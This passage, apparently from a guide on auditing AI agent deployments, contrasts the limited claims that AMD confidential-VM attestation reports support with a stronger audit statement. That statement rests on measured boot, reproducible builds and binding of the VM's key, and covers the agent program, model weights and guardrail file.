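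> At the times listed in Appendix 1, AMD-signed reports described a confidential VM that had launched with the stated virtual firmware on a genuine AMD processor. Its policy prohibited debugging, and AMD's security firmware met the required minimum version. Assuming nobody physically attacked the server, the cloud provider's software could not read the VM's memory or alter it undetected. The reports do not identify the kernel, agent, model or guardrail file, so the auditor draws no conclusion about them.

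The company can earn a stronger statement by using measured direct boot and a verified read-only disk, and by giving the auditor its source code and build instructions. The auditor would also have to confirm that the measured software creates the key named in the report data and never releases it. The report could then say:

> At the times listed in Appendix 1, the server that answered the auditor was a confidential VM launched from the image identified there. The auditor reproduced that image from source code. It contains the named agent program, model weights and guardrail file, and the auditor found no way for an administrator to log in, replace these files or copy the VM's key. This conclusion assumes that nobody physically attacked the server or exploited a flaw in the image. It covers the software the company deployed, not the quality or safety of the code the agent wrote.
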